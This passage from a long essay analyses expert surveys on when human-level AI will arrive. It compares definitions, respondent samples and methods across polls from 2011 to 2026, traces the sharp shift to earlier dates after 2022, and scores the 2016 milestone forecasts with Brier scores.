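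However, Walsh's survey began with a list of 70 occupations, which may have cancelled out the effect of the easier definition, since in 2016 questions about particular jobs pushed dates much later. His news readers went through the same list and still gave 2039, but they had come from an article about a program beating top poker players, which could have pushed their dates earlier.

Walsh's form also offered no year between 2050 and 2075, so 2061 is an estimate. Counting the people who chose 2050 or earlier avoids this problem. The median for the most-cited authors in 2013 was 2050, so at least half of those who named a year chose 2050 or earlier. Fewer than half of Walsh's AI experts did. If a quarter of them chose 2075, for example, a median of 2061 implies that 39% chose 2050 or earlier. With samples of 29 and 200 people, a difference of a dozen percentage points could easily be due to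 chance.

In a second test, from 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This was an easier target than the 2016 one, and the respondents came from the same two conferences. They gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers recalculated by the same method, so the easier target did not bring an earlier date. But 49 people from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019 under the strict definition, and their 50% date was 2076. The difference in wording may therefore have shifted the dates by anywhere from zero to about 15 years. The upper figure is shaky because it comes from a small group whose dates were already slightly later than their colleagues' in 2016.

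The pre-AlexNet question closest to the 2016 definition is Sandberg and Bostrom's from January 2011, about a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median date for a 50% chance was 39 years away in 2011 and 40 years away in 2016. But the 2011 group overlapped heavily with the AGI community, and mainstream researchers would probably have given later dates that year. If so, the wait they expected had shortened by 2016.

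### Who was asked

The 2040 date mostly reflects the views of people at AGI conferences, a group the 2016 survey did not include. The most-cited authors are a fairer comparison. Using their date instead of the combined sample's cuts the gap between the forecast dates from 16 years to 6, or from 17 to 7 with Grace's figure of 2057. Measured in years from each poll, the gap falls from 13 to 3, because the most-cited authors expected HLMI in 37 years and the 2016 respondents expected it in 40.

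AGI researchers were also more optimistic outside polls. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that public predictions made since 2000 in the MIRI collection had a median date of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The second date is almost the same as the 2050 that both groups of mainstream researchers gave in 2013. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists' tendency to enter the field probably explains at most this gap of roughly two decades, since some of the gap may come from expertise.

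Respondents' other answers also suggest that the most-cited authors are the right group to compare with the 2016 respondents. Both groups gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years of HLMI, while the AGI group gave it 90%. The 2016 respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, while the average was 8% among the most-cited authors and 24% in the AGI group. This comparison is rough because a few very worried people can raise an average, but the AGI group is clearly further from the 2016 respondents.

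Müller and Bostrom's invitation named their subject and the book on superintelligence, while the 2016 team's invitation left out its topic. People who considered the subject silly could therefore decline in 2013 before opening the form, but had less reason to do so in 2016. This would make the 2013 dates look too early, and could also account for some of the remaining six-year gap.

With only 29 replies, the most-cited authors' median is also imprecise. If we treat the replies as a random sample of such authors, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere between the 9th and 21st answers in the ranked list. The chapter doesn't print the individual answers, but the middle half of the answers to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 survey ran from 2040 to 2080. If the most-cited authors disagreed as much, their median could be off by about ten years in either direction, which is more than the gap it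 is being used to measure.

### Where the respondents came from

The mix of countries matters at least as much. Grace and colleagues' regression on the 2016 responses implies that a man with average citations and seniority who answered in years would give a 50% date 27 years away if he took his first degree in Asia, 46 years if in Europe and 78 years if in North America. Weighting the regions by their share of the respondents gives about 42 years, close to the actual median of 40.

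If ten in every hundred respondents had come from North America instead of Asia, the forecast date would have been four or five years later. Such a small change in who attended a conference would move the date by more than the three-year difference between the most-cited authors' forecast and the 2016 forecast, and by more than one might expect from a single contest, even one as striking as ImageNet in 2012.

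The regional difference between the two samples does not help to explain why the 2016 dates were later. According to Müller and Bostrom, the United States was "strongly represented" among the most-cited authors, while only about a quarter of the 2016 respondents had studied in North America. Since North Americans gave the latest dates in 2016, a group with as large a share of Americans as the 2013 one would have given later dates than the 2016 sample did. If, for example, 60% had studied in North America, 30% in Europe and 10% in Asia, the regression implies a 50% date about 60 years away, compared with 37 for the most-cited authors in 2013.

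There are good reasons to doubt such a large shift towards pessimism. Müller and Bostrom don't report how many of the 29 were American, and an American professor may have taken a first degree in Asia. Nobody knows whether the regional gap existed in 2013, and without an explanation for it, there is no way to project it backwards. If the gap opened up later, it would be one of the changes of opinion that the comparison is meant to detect.

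In April 2013, members of the Greek AI association put the 50% date at 2050, 37 years ahead. In 2016, the regression estimate for people who had studied in Europe was about 46 years ahead. This rough comparison within Europe again suggests a later date, but the 2016 definition was harder to meet and only 26 Greek members replied.

### Years, probabilities and averages

Müller and Bostrom asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability. In 2016, only half of the people who answered the direct question about HLMI gave a year, and their median of 40 years is the only 2016 figure comparable with the earlier polls. The other half gave probabilities and were apparently more pessimistic, but Müller and Bostrom's groups never answered that form of the question, so those answers can't show whether opinion had moved.

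The better-known 2016 figure of 45 years, or 2061, combines the two forms of the question and averages all respondents' curves. AI Impacts lists it in the same column as the 2040 and 2050 of earlier polls, which makes the 50% date look 21 years later than 2040 instead of 16. The list also hides most of the change in the 10% date, which appears to move only from 2022 for the AGI group to 2025 in 2016, although the comparable 2016 figure is 2031.

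The method of averaging also matters. *Forecasting AI Progress* took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that define a person's curve, and got 2058 from the 2016 survey. The same answers can therefore produce 2056, 2058 or 2061.

Even the comparable question differed slightly between the two surveys. The 2013 form offered a menu of calendar years, while the 2016 form asked how many years HLMI would take. People like round numbers, and a round calendar year is usually not a round number of years away. Someone who vaguely expected HLMI in a bit under four decades would probably have chosen 2050 in 2013, which was 37 years away, and written "40" in 2016. This alone could explain the three-year difference in how far away the median forecasts put HLMI. The medians were exactly 2050 and exactly 40 years, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

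Müller and Bostrom's definition also mentioned professions, so the 2016 question on full automation of labor, with its median of 90 years, is arguably a better match. That would make the gap about 66 years. But Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave early dates even with professions in the definition, so the late dates in 2016 are probably due to the series of jobs that came before the question.

### What the passage of time explains

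The forecast dates were bound to move somewhat later because HLMI had not arrived by 2016. Linear interpolation between the combined 2012–2013 medians gives the size of this shift.

Most replies arrived around the turn of 2013, so the curve starts at zero at the end of 2012 and rises one percentage point a year to 10% at the end of 2022. By the middle of 2016 it had reached about 3.5%, but HLMI had not appeared. Excluding those 3.5 points leaves 96.5, half of which is 48.25. The new 50% date is therefore when the original curve reaches 3.5 + 48.25 = 51.75%.

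The original curve reaches 50% at the end of 2040 and 90% at the end of 2075, an average rise of about 1.14 points a year. At that rate, the extra 1.75 points take another 1.5 years, which moves the 50% date from 2040 to about 2042. In general, the date moves by half of the used-up probability divided by the slope of the curve near its middle.

The same calculation for the most-cited authors gives a shift of less than a year. They had assigned under 3 percentage points of probability to the three years to mid-2016, and their curve was steeper after 2050. The passage of time explains about 2 of the 16 years in the headline comparison and about 1 of the 6 years in the fairer one.

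The straight lines are an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Most people would probably put less probability on the first few years than on the early 2020s, which would make the drift smaller. Even if nearly all of the first 10% had belonged to the years before mid-2016, the combined 50% date would have moved by only a little over four years. A more serious limitation is that the three medians come from different people, so they don't form anyone's actual forecast. The calculation also accounts only for HLMI not having arrived. Someone who expected it by 2025 would also have expected striking forerunners by 2016, and would have moved their date further if they thought these were missing.

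People who always say "about 37 years from now" would have moved their date from 2050 to 2053 in the three years between the polls. That is more than a consistent forecaster's date would have moved, and it would account for half of the six-year gap. The medians don't show whether the later dates came from this habit or from a real loss of confidence.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni's March 2016 poll surveyed senior AI researchers, like the most-cited authors, but it asked about superintelligence, so it doesn't directly check the forecasts of human-level AI. According to AI Impacts, Etzioni asked only when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which he defined, citing Nick Bostrom's book, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Two-thirds of respondents said in more than 25 years, and a quarter said never.

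Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that his results showed few experts saw superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that he had not asked about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked about them, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni's numbers could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Etzioni replied in November 2016 that all three agreed on the need for data but still differed on many details.

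Dafoe and Russell were right that the polls were consistent, but that is little evidence of whether researchers had changed their minds. The "more than 25 years" option in Etzioni's March 2016 poll covered every date after 2041. A researcher who expected HLMI in 2050, and superintelligence some decades later, would have chosen it, and would still have chosen it after moving the HLMI date to 2040 or 2060. Walsh also found the comparison difficult. He wrote that the results look similar if one treats Etzioni's question as equivalent to asking when HLMI would be 90% likely, but that the question was ambiguous and the answer options were too broad.

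### Faster progress without an earlier date

Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents who answered the question said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. It seems odd that they did not also expect HLMI sooner than earlier researchers had, but the two views could be consistent in several ways.

One explanation is that a burst of progress changes a distant forecast very little unless the forecaster expects it to last. Suppose that in 2013 a researcher expected HLMI in 2050, after 37 more years of work at the usual pace, and that the pace then doubled. By 2016 the field would have done six years' worth of work in three. She would then expect HLMI in 2047 if she thought the pace would return to normal, or around 2032 if she thought it would stay doubled.

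A forecaster might also have expected the speed-up. If she thought AI improved exponentially, her forecast of 2050 would already include an acceleration, and seeing it happen would give her no reason to change the date. The survey doesn't distinguish respondents who were surprised by how fast progress was in the second half of their careers from those who had expected it.

Success can also show researchers how much is left to do. AI Impacts reports answers to a question about whether worries over future AI risks were due to misunderstandings, and which misunderstandings mattered most. Of the 74 people who described a misunderstanding, 13 said others underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate, and 9 said others underestimated the distance to general or open-ended abilities. Only 2 said people overestimated the distance to strong AI. Many researchers evidently thought the public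 was too excited. But the question was about worries over risk, so it invited answers about excessive alarm and probably drew few about excessive calm.

Alexander suggested a related reason why respondents gave a late date for automating AI research. Respondents know from experience how hard every part of their own work is, but may think writing a bestseller takes little more than being good with words. If so, researchers who spent the boom years fixing the faults of neural networks could have become more aware of the difficulties even as the results improved.

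It's also possible that researchers don't connect recent progress with human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The best evidence comes from 2019, when *Forecasting AI Progress* found earlier 50% dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, but almost no change in the date for HLMI. It also found no statistically significant correlation between people's milestone forecasts and their HLMI forecasts. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the survey could have missed a weak correlation. Still, if people had based their HLMI dates on what they expected in the next few years, the two sets of dates would probably have moved together.

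This last explanation has the most direct support, and it fits the careless treatment of definitions. People may have a vague idea that human-level AI is several decades away and answer with a number near 40 years whenever someone asks. They can then see three years of remarkable progress in their own field without reconsidering that number. Some did think about it carefully, and they may have concluded that the boom would fade or that hard problems remained.

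The 10% date also moved later, so the boom doesn't seem to have raised the chance of an early arrival while leaving the middle of the forecast unchanged. The date went from 2024 among the most-cited authors, which was 11 years away, to 2031 in 2016, which was 15 years away. Walsh's AI experts gave 2035 under the old definition. The harder definition may explain the shift to 2031, but not the shift to 2035.

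### How far opinion can have moved

The fairest comparison is between the most-cited authors' date of 2050 and the 2016 median of 2056. The passage of time accounts for about one year of this six-year gap. If the harder definition had no effect, the remaining five years would be a real shift towards later dates. If it added 15 years, researchers would have given about 2041 under the old definition, which would be a real shift of about ten years towards earlier dates after allowing for the passage of time. Rounding could move either figure by two or three years.

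Adjusting for the regional mix would push the whole range later. In the hypothetical example with 60% of respondents from North America, the 2016 forecast moves back by about 18 years, so the shift could be more than 20 years later. The correction would be smaller if many of the most-cited authors had foreign first degrees. The data therefore allow a shift of anywhere from about ten years earlier to more than twenty years later, and the 2013 median adds further uncertainty because it rests on 29 people. A change of a few years in either direction fits most easily, because it doesn't need a large effect from the definition or the regional mix.

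A large shift towards earlier dates is much harder to reconcile with the surveys. If mainstream researchers had brought their date forward by about twenty years, the harder definition would have to add its full 15 years, which puts the 2016 date at about 2041 under the old definition. The 2013 median would also have to be about ten years too early by chance, with a true value near 2060, and the regional mix would have to make no difference. Walsh's experts would have to have answered 2061 because of the list of occupations and the gaps in his menu, while expecting HLMI about twenty years sooner.

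## How the expected dates moved in surveys from 2018 to 2026

Machine learning researchers' 50% date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and the summer of 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Early in those 14 months, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most of the public to large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text). Any sharp change of opinion in the surveys came ten years after AlexNet and followed a different advance.

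### A share of all paid tasks

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee of Auburn University tried to avoid the dispute over definitions by asking when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). They approached attendees at random at two general conferences in Stockholm and at a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague that included that year's AGI conference. They received 164 complete replies.

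The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 50% of tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. These forecasts covered the combined abilities of many narrow programs. For a single, broadly capable system, the median was 32.5 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore doubled the wait for narrow programs, moving the expected date from 2043 to 2068. Müller and Bostrom's "most professions" probably falls between the 50% and 90% thresholds, and the 2016 definition, every task, is at least as hard as 99%. On these figures, the harder definition could explain the whole gap between the 2012–2013 and 2016 dates. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about each threshold in ascending order, which encourages them to space out their answers, much as the series of jobs did in 2016, while people who see only one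 definition have no such prompt.

The respondents also expected progress to slow. They estimated that AI could do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. At that pace, AI would reach 99% soon after 2038, three decades before the date they gave. They evidently thought the last tasks would be much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

People from the Prague conference, who made up 27% of the sample, gave earlier dates with less uncertainty, as AGI researchers had in earlier polls. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated as "never". All fifteen did so for the 99% thresholds, but only five did for the 50% threshold.

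### Going back to the same people

The next year, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. The team knew of no earlier study that had resurveyed the respondents of an AI forecasting survey. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, 84 people replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016.

These 49 people saw the 2016 definition of HLMI again, in the same framing as before. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, which put HLMI 57 years away instead of 46. Time passing without HLMI would have moved a consistent forecaster's date by only a year or two.

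However, the shift was not statistically significant. The team used randomization tests, which measure how often a gap this large would appear if the survey year did not affect the answers. Such a gap appeared more than 5% of the time. The 49 forecasts differed by decades, so the tests could have missed even a substantial change of opinion. The result is weak evidence that these researchers became more pessimistic and slightly better evidence that they did not become much more optimistic.

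People with first degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied to the second survey and 29% of those who did not. Since Asian respondents gave much earlier dates in 2016, this imbalance probably helps explain why the 49 repeat respondents started at 2062, a few years later than the whole sample. It can't explain why their date then moved later, because the same people answered both times.

Zhang's team also surveyed 296 new people, who had published at the 2018 editions of the two conferences used in 2016. The new respondents' combined forecast was 2060. They saw the easier 90% definition, and the team also combined their answers differently.

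Grace and colleagues had averaged the respondents' curves, but Zhang's team drew one gamma curve from the median *k* and the median *θ*. Suppose three people have curves with *k* = 2 and *θ* of 10, 20 and 100 years. The median *θ* is 20, so the single curve reaches 50% after 34 years and 90% after 78. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after 37 years but doesn't reach 90% until 244 years, because the most sceptical person's curve still makes up a third of the average.

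The choice of method therefore has little effect on the 50% date in this example but a very large effect on the 90% date. In the real data, the two methods likewise gave nearly the same 50% date for 2019, and the median method gave a steeper curve. The two-year difference between 2060 and 2058, the median method's date for 2016, was not significant either.

The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates for some narrower tasks than the people asked in 2016. They expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, against 2059 in the earlier survey. They expected AI to do well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, 29 years earlier, and to prove theorems fit for leading journals 12 years earlier. The 2019 question also set a stricter condition. It required that somebody had built the system and made it public, while the 2016 question required only that a leading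 laboratory could build it within a year if it chose to.

*Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that recent advances in language processing may explain the earlier date for AI writing a bestseller. Researchers had apparently adjusted the forecasts that those advances most obviously affected, but their date for HLMI did not change. In a review of existing surveys published in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, Zhang and colleagues concluded that forecasts had been moving later since 2016, with most group dates between 2040 and 2070.

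### The drop after 2022

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey between June and August 2022, again with researchers who had published at the same two conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The table shows the aggregate forecasts, all using the 2016 definitions.

| Asked | Replies analysed | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation | Years ahead |
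|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The 2022 and 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for December 2024 from Portfolio. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a difference too small to matter.)

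Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for HLMI moved one year earlier. Updating the 2016 aggregate forecast only for the fact that HLMI had not yet arrived would have moved the date to about 2064, so the 2022 respondents were perhaps four years more optimistic than the updated forecast. GPT-3, a language model that could write passable essays, was released during this period. The expected date for full automation of labor moved 26 years later, so the answers to the two questions together show no clear change of opinion.

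OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in October 2023, after what it calls "an eventful fourteen months". The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, and the equivalent date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. They also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

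The questions about HLMI and full automation had always given very different dates, but this time the expected wait fell by a similar proportion for both, 37% for HLMI and 35% for full automation. Between October 2023 and December 2024 it fell by a further 25% and 20%, respectively. An ambiguity in one of the questions is therefore unlikely to be the cause, because it would have had to start affecting both questions at the same time and to about the same degree.

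Repeating a survey word for word is useful mainly because the change between rounds can be trustworthy even when the dates themselves are not. Nobody knows whether 2042 or 2098 better represents what researchers believe, and Adamczewski has shown how much any such date depends on the analysts' judgement. But if the wording and the arithmetic bias every round in the same way, subtracting one round's date from the next largely cancels the bias.

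The timing still can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone, because GPT-4 and many other new systems came out in the same interval. No survey took place between late 2022 and October 2023 to separate their effects. The 2022 survey also followed a gap of more than two years, during which opinion could have shifted and shifted back.

### Different people each time

The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew respondents from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added a third, ICLR, along with two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The number of respondents nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, so part of the 13-year drop could have come from asking different people.

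A change in the regional mix of respondents can't explain the 13-year drop on its own, assuming the gap between regions' forecasts had not grown since 2016. Judging by the 2016 data, a drop that large would need almost 30% of respondents to have studied in Asia instead of North America, but only about a quarter of the 2016 respondents had studied in North America.

Adding general AI conferences is also unlikely to explain the drop. Walsh recruited his AI experts from AAAI and IJCAI, and in 2017 they gave a date of 2061 for an easier definition of human-level AI than AI Impacts used. Including people like them should not have made the date much earlier unless their opinions had also changed. The new venues may still explain some of the drop, but several effects would have to combine to explain most of it.

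The December 2024 survey has a different weakness, its low response rate. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, about half that of 2016. After removing people invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 replies. As fewer people reply, those who do may increasingly be the ones who care most about the subject. The median estimate among respondents of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. That rise could reflect a real increase in worry or a greater tendency for worried people to answer.

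One bias probably works in the other direction. According to Portfolio, the team thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it took its names. The heads of these companies expect faster progress than the typical expert does. If their researchers agree with them, a sample with more of these researchers would have given an earlier date.

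The five-year shift between 2023 and 2024 is therefore less certain than the 13-year shift before it. It is also out of date, because AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the results.

### Two polls from 2026

More recent dates come from a different group of people, so they don't continue the same series. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

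The institute's date of 2050 is not directly comparable with 2042, so it does not show that experts moved their forecasts later. The institute's panel includes economists and others who do not publish at machine learning conferences. The institute also asked about a different target, an AI better than a top-10% professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This target leaves out the manual work that counts towards HLMI but sets a higher standard for office work.

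The institute's date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the 50% date assuming this happens. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, or half of 80%. The unconditional 50% date is the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That would be around 2062 if the conditional probability rose steadily from 50% in 2050 to 100% in 2100, and earlier if it rose faster at first. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two questions. AI Impacts fits curves that eventually reach 100%, so its dates don't depend on such a condition.

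The panel members also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the institute's 2025 results, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and another quarter gave 30%.

A small poll from October 2026 gives far earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers a survey by the website Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The survey defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than any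 worker.

Since 52.4% also said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must have held that view while thinking AGI was already here or at most five years away. We can't learn much about the field from this poll because it was small and its respondents were loosely selected. But it shows how far a forecast date can move when some respondents take "AGI" to mean something they think they can already use.

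### Did researchers under-react?

The fall from 2061 to 2042 could mean that researchers were too slow to take deep learning seriously. We can test this without waiting for HLMI, because a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2050 but is sure she will say 60% next year, she already has reason to say 60% today.

A forecaster who now gives a probability of 40% can still expect to change her mind. For example, there may be a one-in-three chance that next year's news will raise her probability to 60% and a two-in-three chance that it will lower it to 30%. The weighted average of these outcomes is 40%, her current forecast. Over many forecasts, her revisions should cancel out. If they keep going the same way, she is probably absorbing the news too slowly.

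The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed year. A 50% date is slightly different because it drifts later as time passes without HLMI. The AI Impacts dates moved earlier despite this drift, so the researchers do slightly worse on the test than the table suggests.

Even so, three revisions are far too few to show that the forecasters were biased. All three moved the expected date earlier, but if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The revision between 2016 and 2022 was also only one year, so most of the evidence comes from the two later revisions, which would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

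The earlier record doesn't have a consistent direction either. The dates from the most-cited authors in 2013 and from the 2016 respondents moved slightly later, and those of the 49 people Zhang's team questioned twice moved 14 years later. Extrapolating from these revisions in 2019 would have led to the expectation that dates would keep moving later. If researchers under-reacted to the 2012 breakthrough, the same people should have been moving their dates earlier by 2019, but the only panel that questioned the same people twice shows no sign of this.

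The changes in milestone dates look less like chance. Of the 18 milestones in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, 13 moved earlier. If each were equally likely to move earlier or later, independently of the others, 13 or more would move earlier only about one time in twenty. But the milestones are not independent, because a single advance in language processing could have brought forward the dates for writing a bestselling novel and several other language tasks.

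It is easier to argue that researchers learned slowly after 2022. Their date moved by 13 years and then by five, as it would if they under-reacted and closed about 60% of the remaining gap to the right date in each survey. If that pattern continued, the date would settle near 2039 without further news. But there was plenty of further news, including OpenAI's preview, three months before the 2024 survey, of the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even researchers who had responded perfectly to ChatGPT could reasonably have moved their date again.

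Forecasters can also revise their dates repeatedly in one direction because events keep surprising them. Someone who gave fast progress a 20% chance in 2016, and then saw it happen, would have had to move her expected dates earlier year after year, even though 20% may have been a sensible estimate at the time. Many forecasts on different subjects are needed to distinguish bad luck from bad judgement.

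The changing samples cause a deeper problem, because the rule applies to one person's revisions. A field's forecasts can move predictably towards earlier dates even if every individual in it forecasts perfectly, because a boom attracts newcomers who expect more from AI. To test under-reaction properly, pollsters would have to ask the same people in every round for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists repeated questions as a strength of surveys, because they can show how experts respond to events such as the release of GPT-3. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel may eventually supply enough data, though it began too late to record the reaction to ChatGPT.

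### The pioneers

Dated statements by one person, such as Geoffrey Hinton, avoid the problem of changing samples. In November 2015 the *New Yorker* reported that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. That was at least 55 years away, much further than the typical respondent predicted in any of the expert polls of 2012–2016, even though Hinton's own team had won the ImageNet contest with AlexNet three years earlier.

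When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he no longer thought so. That month he put the figure at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He attributed the change to large language models, which seemed to him to store far more knowledge than a person does in far fewer connections. The expected dates in the surveys moved earlier around the same time.

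*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Hinton recently called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. This implies at least a 10% chance that machines powerful enough to do so will exist by the mid-2030s. In 2015 he had ruled out even human-level AI until well after the mid-2030s.

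Yoshua Bengio has described a similar change of mind. According to International Business Times, he said in a TED talk that he and others had expected AI to take decades or centuries, and that it might now take only a few years. This is weaker evidence than Hinton's because Bengio was recalling his former opinion, and people tend to simplify what they used to think. Hinton's recollection, by contrast, roughly matches what he told the *New Yorker*.

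Both men also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which is about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and improve one another at an accelerating pace. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Co-writing such a paper means taking the possibility seriously, but it doesn't commit anyone to a date.

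Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. "At least a decade" is compatible with his colleagues' median forecast of 2042 in December 2024, although people often treat him as the sceptic of the three. LeCun and Hinton disagree mostly about whether human-level AI could come in the next few years.

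Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep learning project, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Critics and supporters have repeated the remark since, but it gives no date for human-level AI. He could have said it whether he expected human-level AI in 2050 or in 2150, so the remark can't show whether he later changed his timeline.

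## How accurate the 2016 forecasts have been

Nobody can check a forecast of HLMI yet, but the 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, and many of those dates have passed. Grace and colleagues hoped the milestones would eventually show how reliable the experts were. So far the respondents seem to have judged the overall pace of progress well. They underestimated progress in language and mathematics, and overestimated it in some computer games and in folding laundry.

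### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for her other probabilities. A single forecast can't show whether she is well calibrated, because even if she is, about three in ten of the events she calls 70% likely won't happen.

Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on three days in ten in some town, and a forecaster there says "30%" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also takes account of how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones:

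Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Suppose a researcher gives a 90% chance to a program beating poker champions, 60% to a robot folding laundry and 20% to a program writing a bestseller, and only the poker forecast comes true. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.14. If she had given laundry 90% as well, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.29. Answering 50% every time would have given her an average of 0.25. The rain forecaster scores 0.21, because her gap is 0.7 on three days in ten and 0.3 on the other seven.

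### From median dates to a score

Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, calculated a Brier score for the milestones in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He used the median answers of people who had named years, because the question that asked for percentages covered periods of at least ten years, none of which had ended.

The survey had asked when a leading laboratory would be able to do a task within a year, so Levermore assumed that anything a laboratory had shown publicly by February 2023 had been feasible a year earlier, about 5.5 years after the survey. He needed the probability that respondents had given each milestone at 5.5 years, but he had only their dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, so he used the probability attached to the latest date that had passed. The dates for folding laundry were 2, 5.5 and 10 years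 after the survey, so he assigned it 50%. The dates for writing simple Python programs were 3, 10 and 20 years, so he assigned it 10%, although 5.5 years is more than a third of the way from the 10% date to the 50% date. For four milestones, even the 10% date had not passed, and he rounded their probabilities up to 10%.

He then judged which milestones AI had reached.

| Probability at 5.5 years | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
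|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

AI had reached ten milestones, and Levermore roughly estimates that the 2016 respondents had expected nine. The forecasts' Brier score, which is their average squared error, was 0.21. Forecasting 50% for every milestone would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. About 70% of the total error came from six milestones that were reached despite a forecast of only 10%, each with a squared error of 0.81.

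Levermore first published a score of 0.19. Two days later he changed his mind about two milestones, deciding that AI had not yet beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft but could now explain the moves of a game-playing program to a layman. His count of milestones met stayed at ten. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because that forecast stood at 50%. The score changed only because of the 10% forecast for explaining moves, whose squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81.

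Changing several judgements about which milestones were reached could change the conclusion. Levermore put the number reached at between 7 and 15, with 90% confidence. If five more of the 10% milestones had been reached, the score would have been 0.34, and if three fewer had, 0.14. The grader's judgement can therefore move the score by more than the gap between the forecasts' 0.21 and the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

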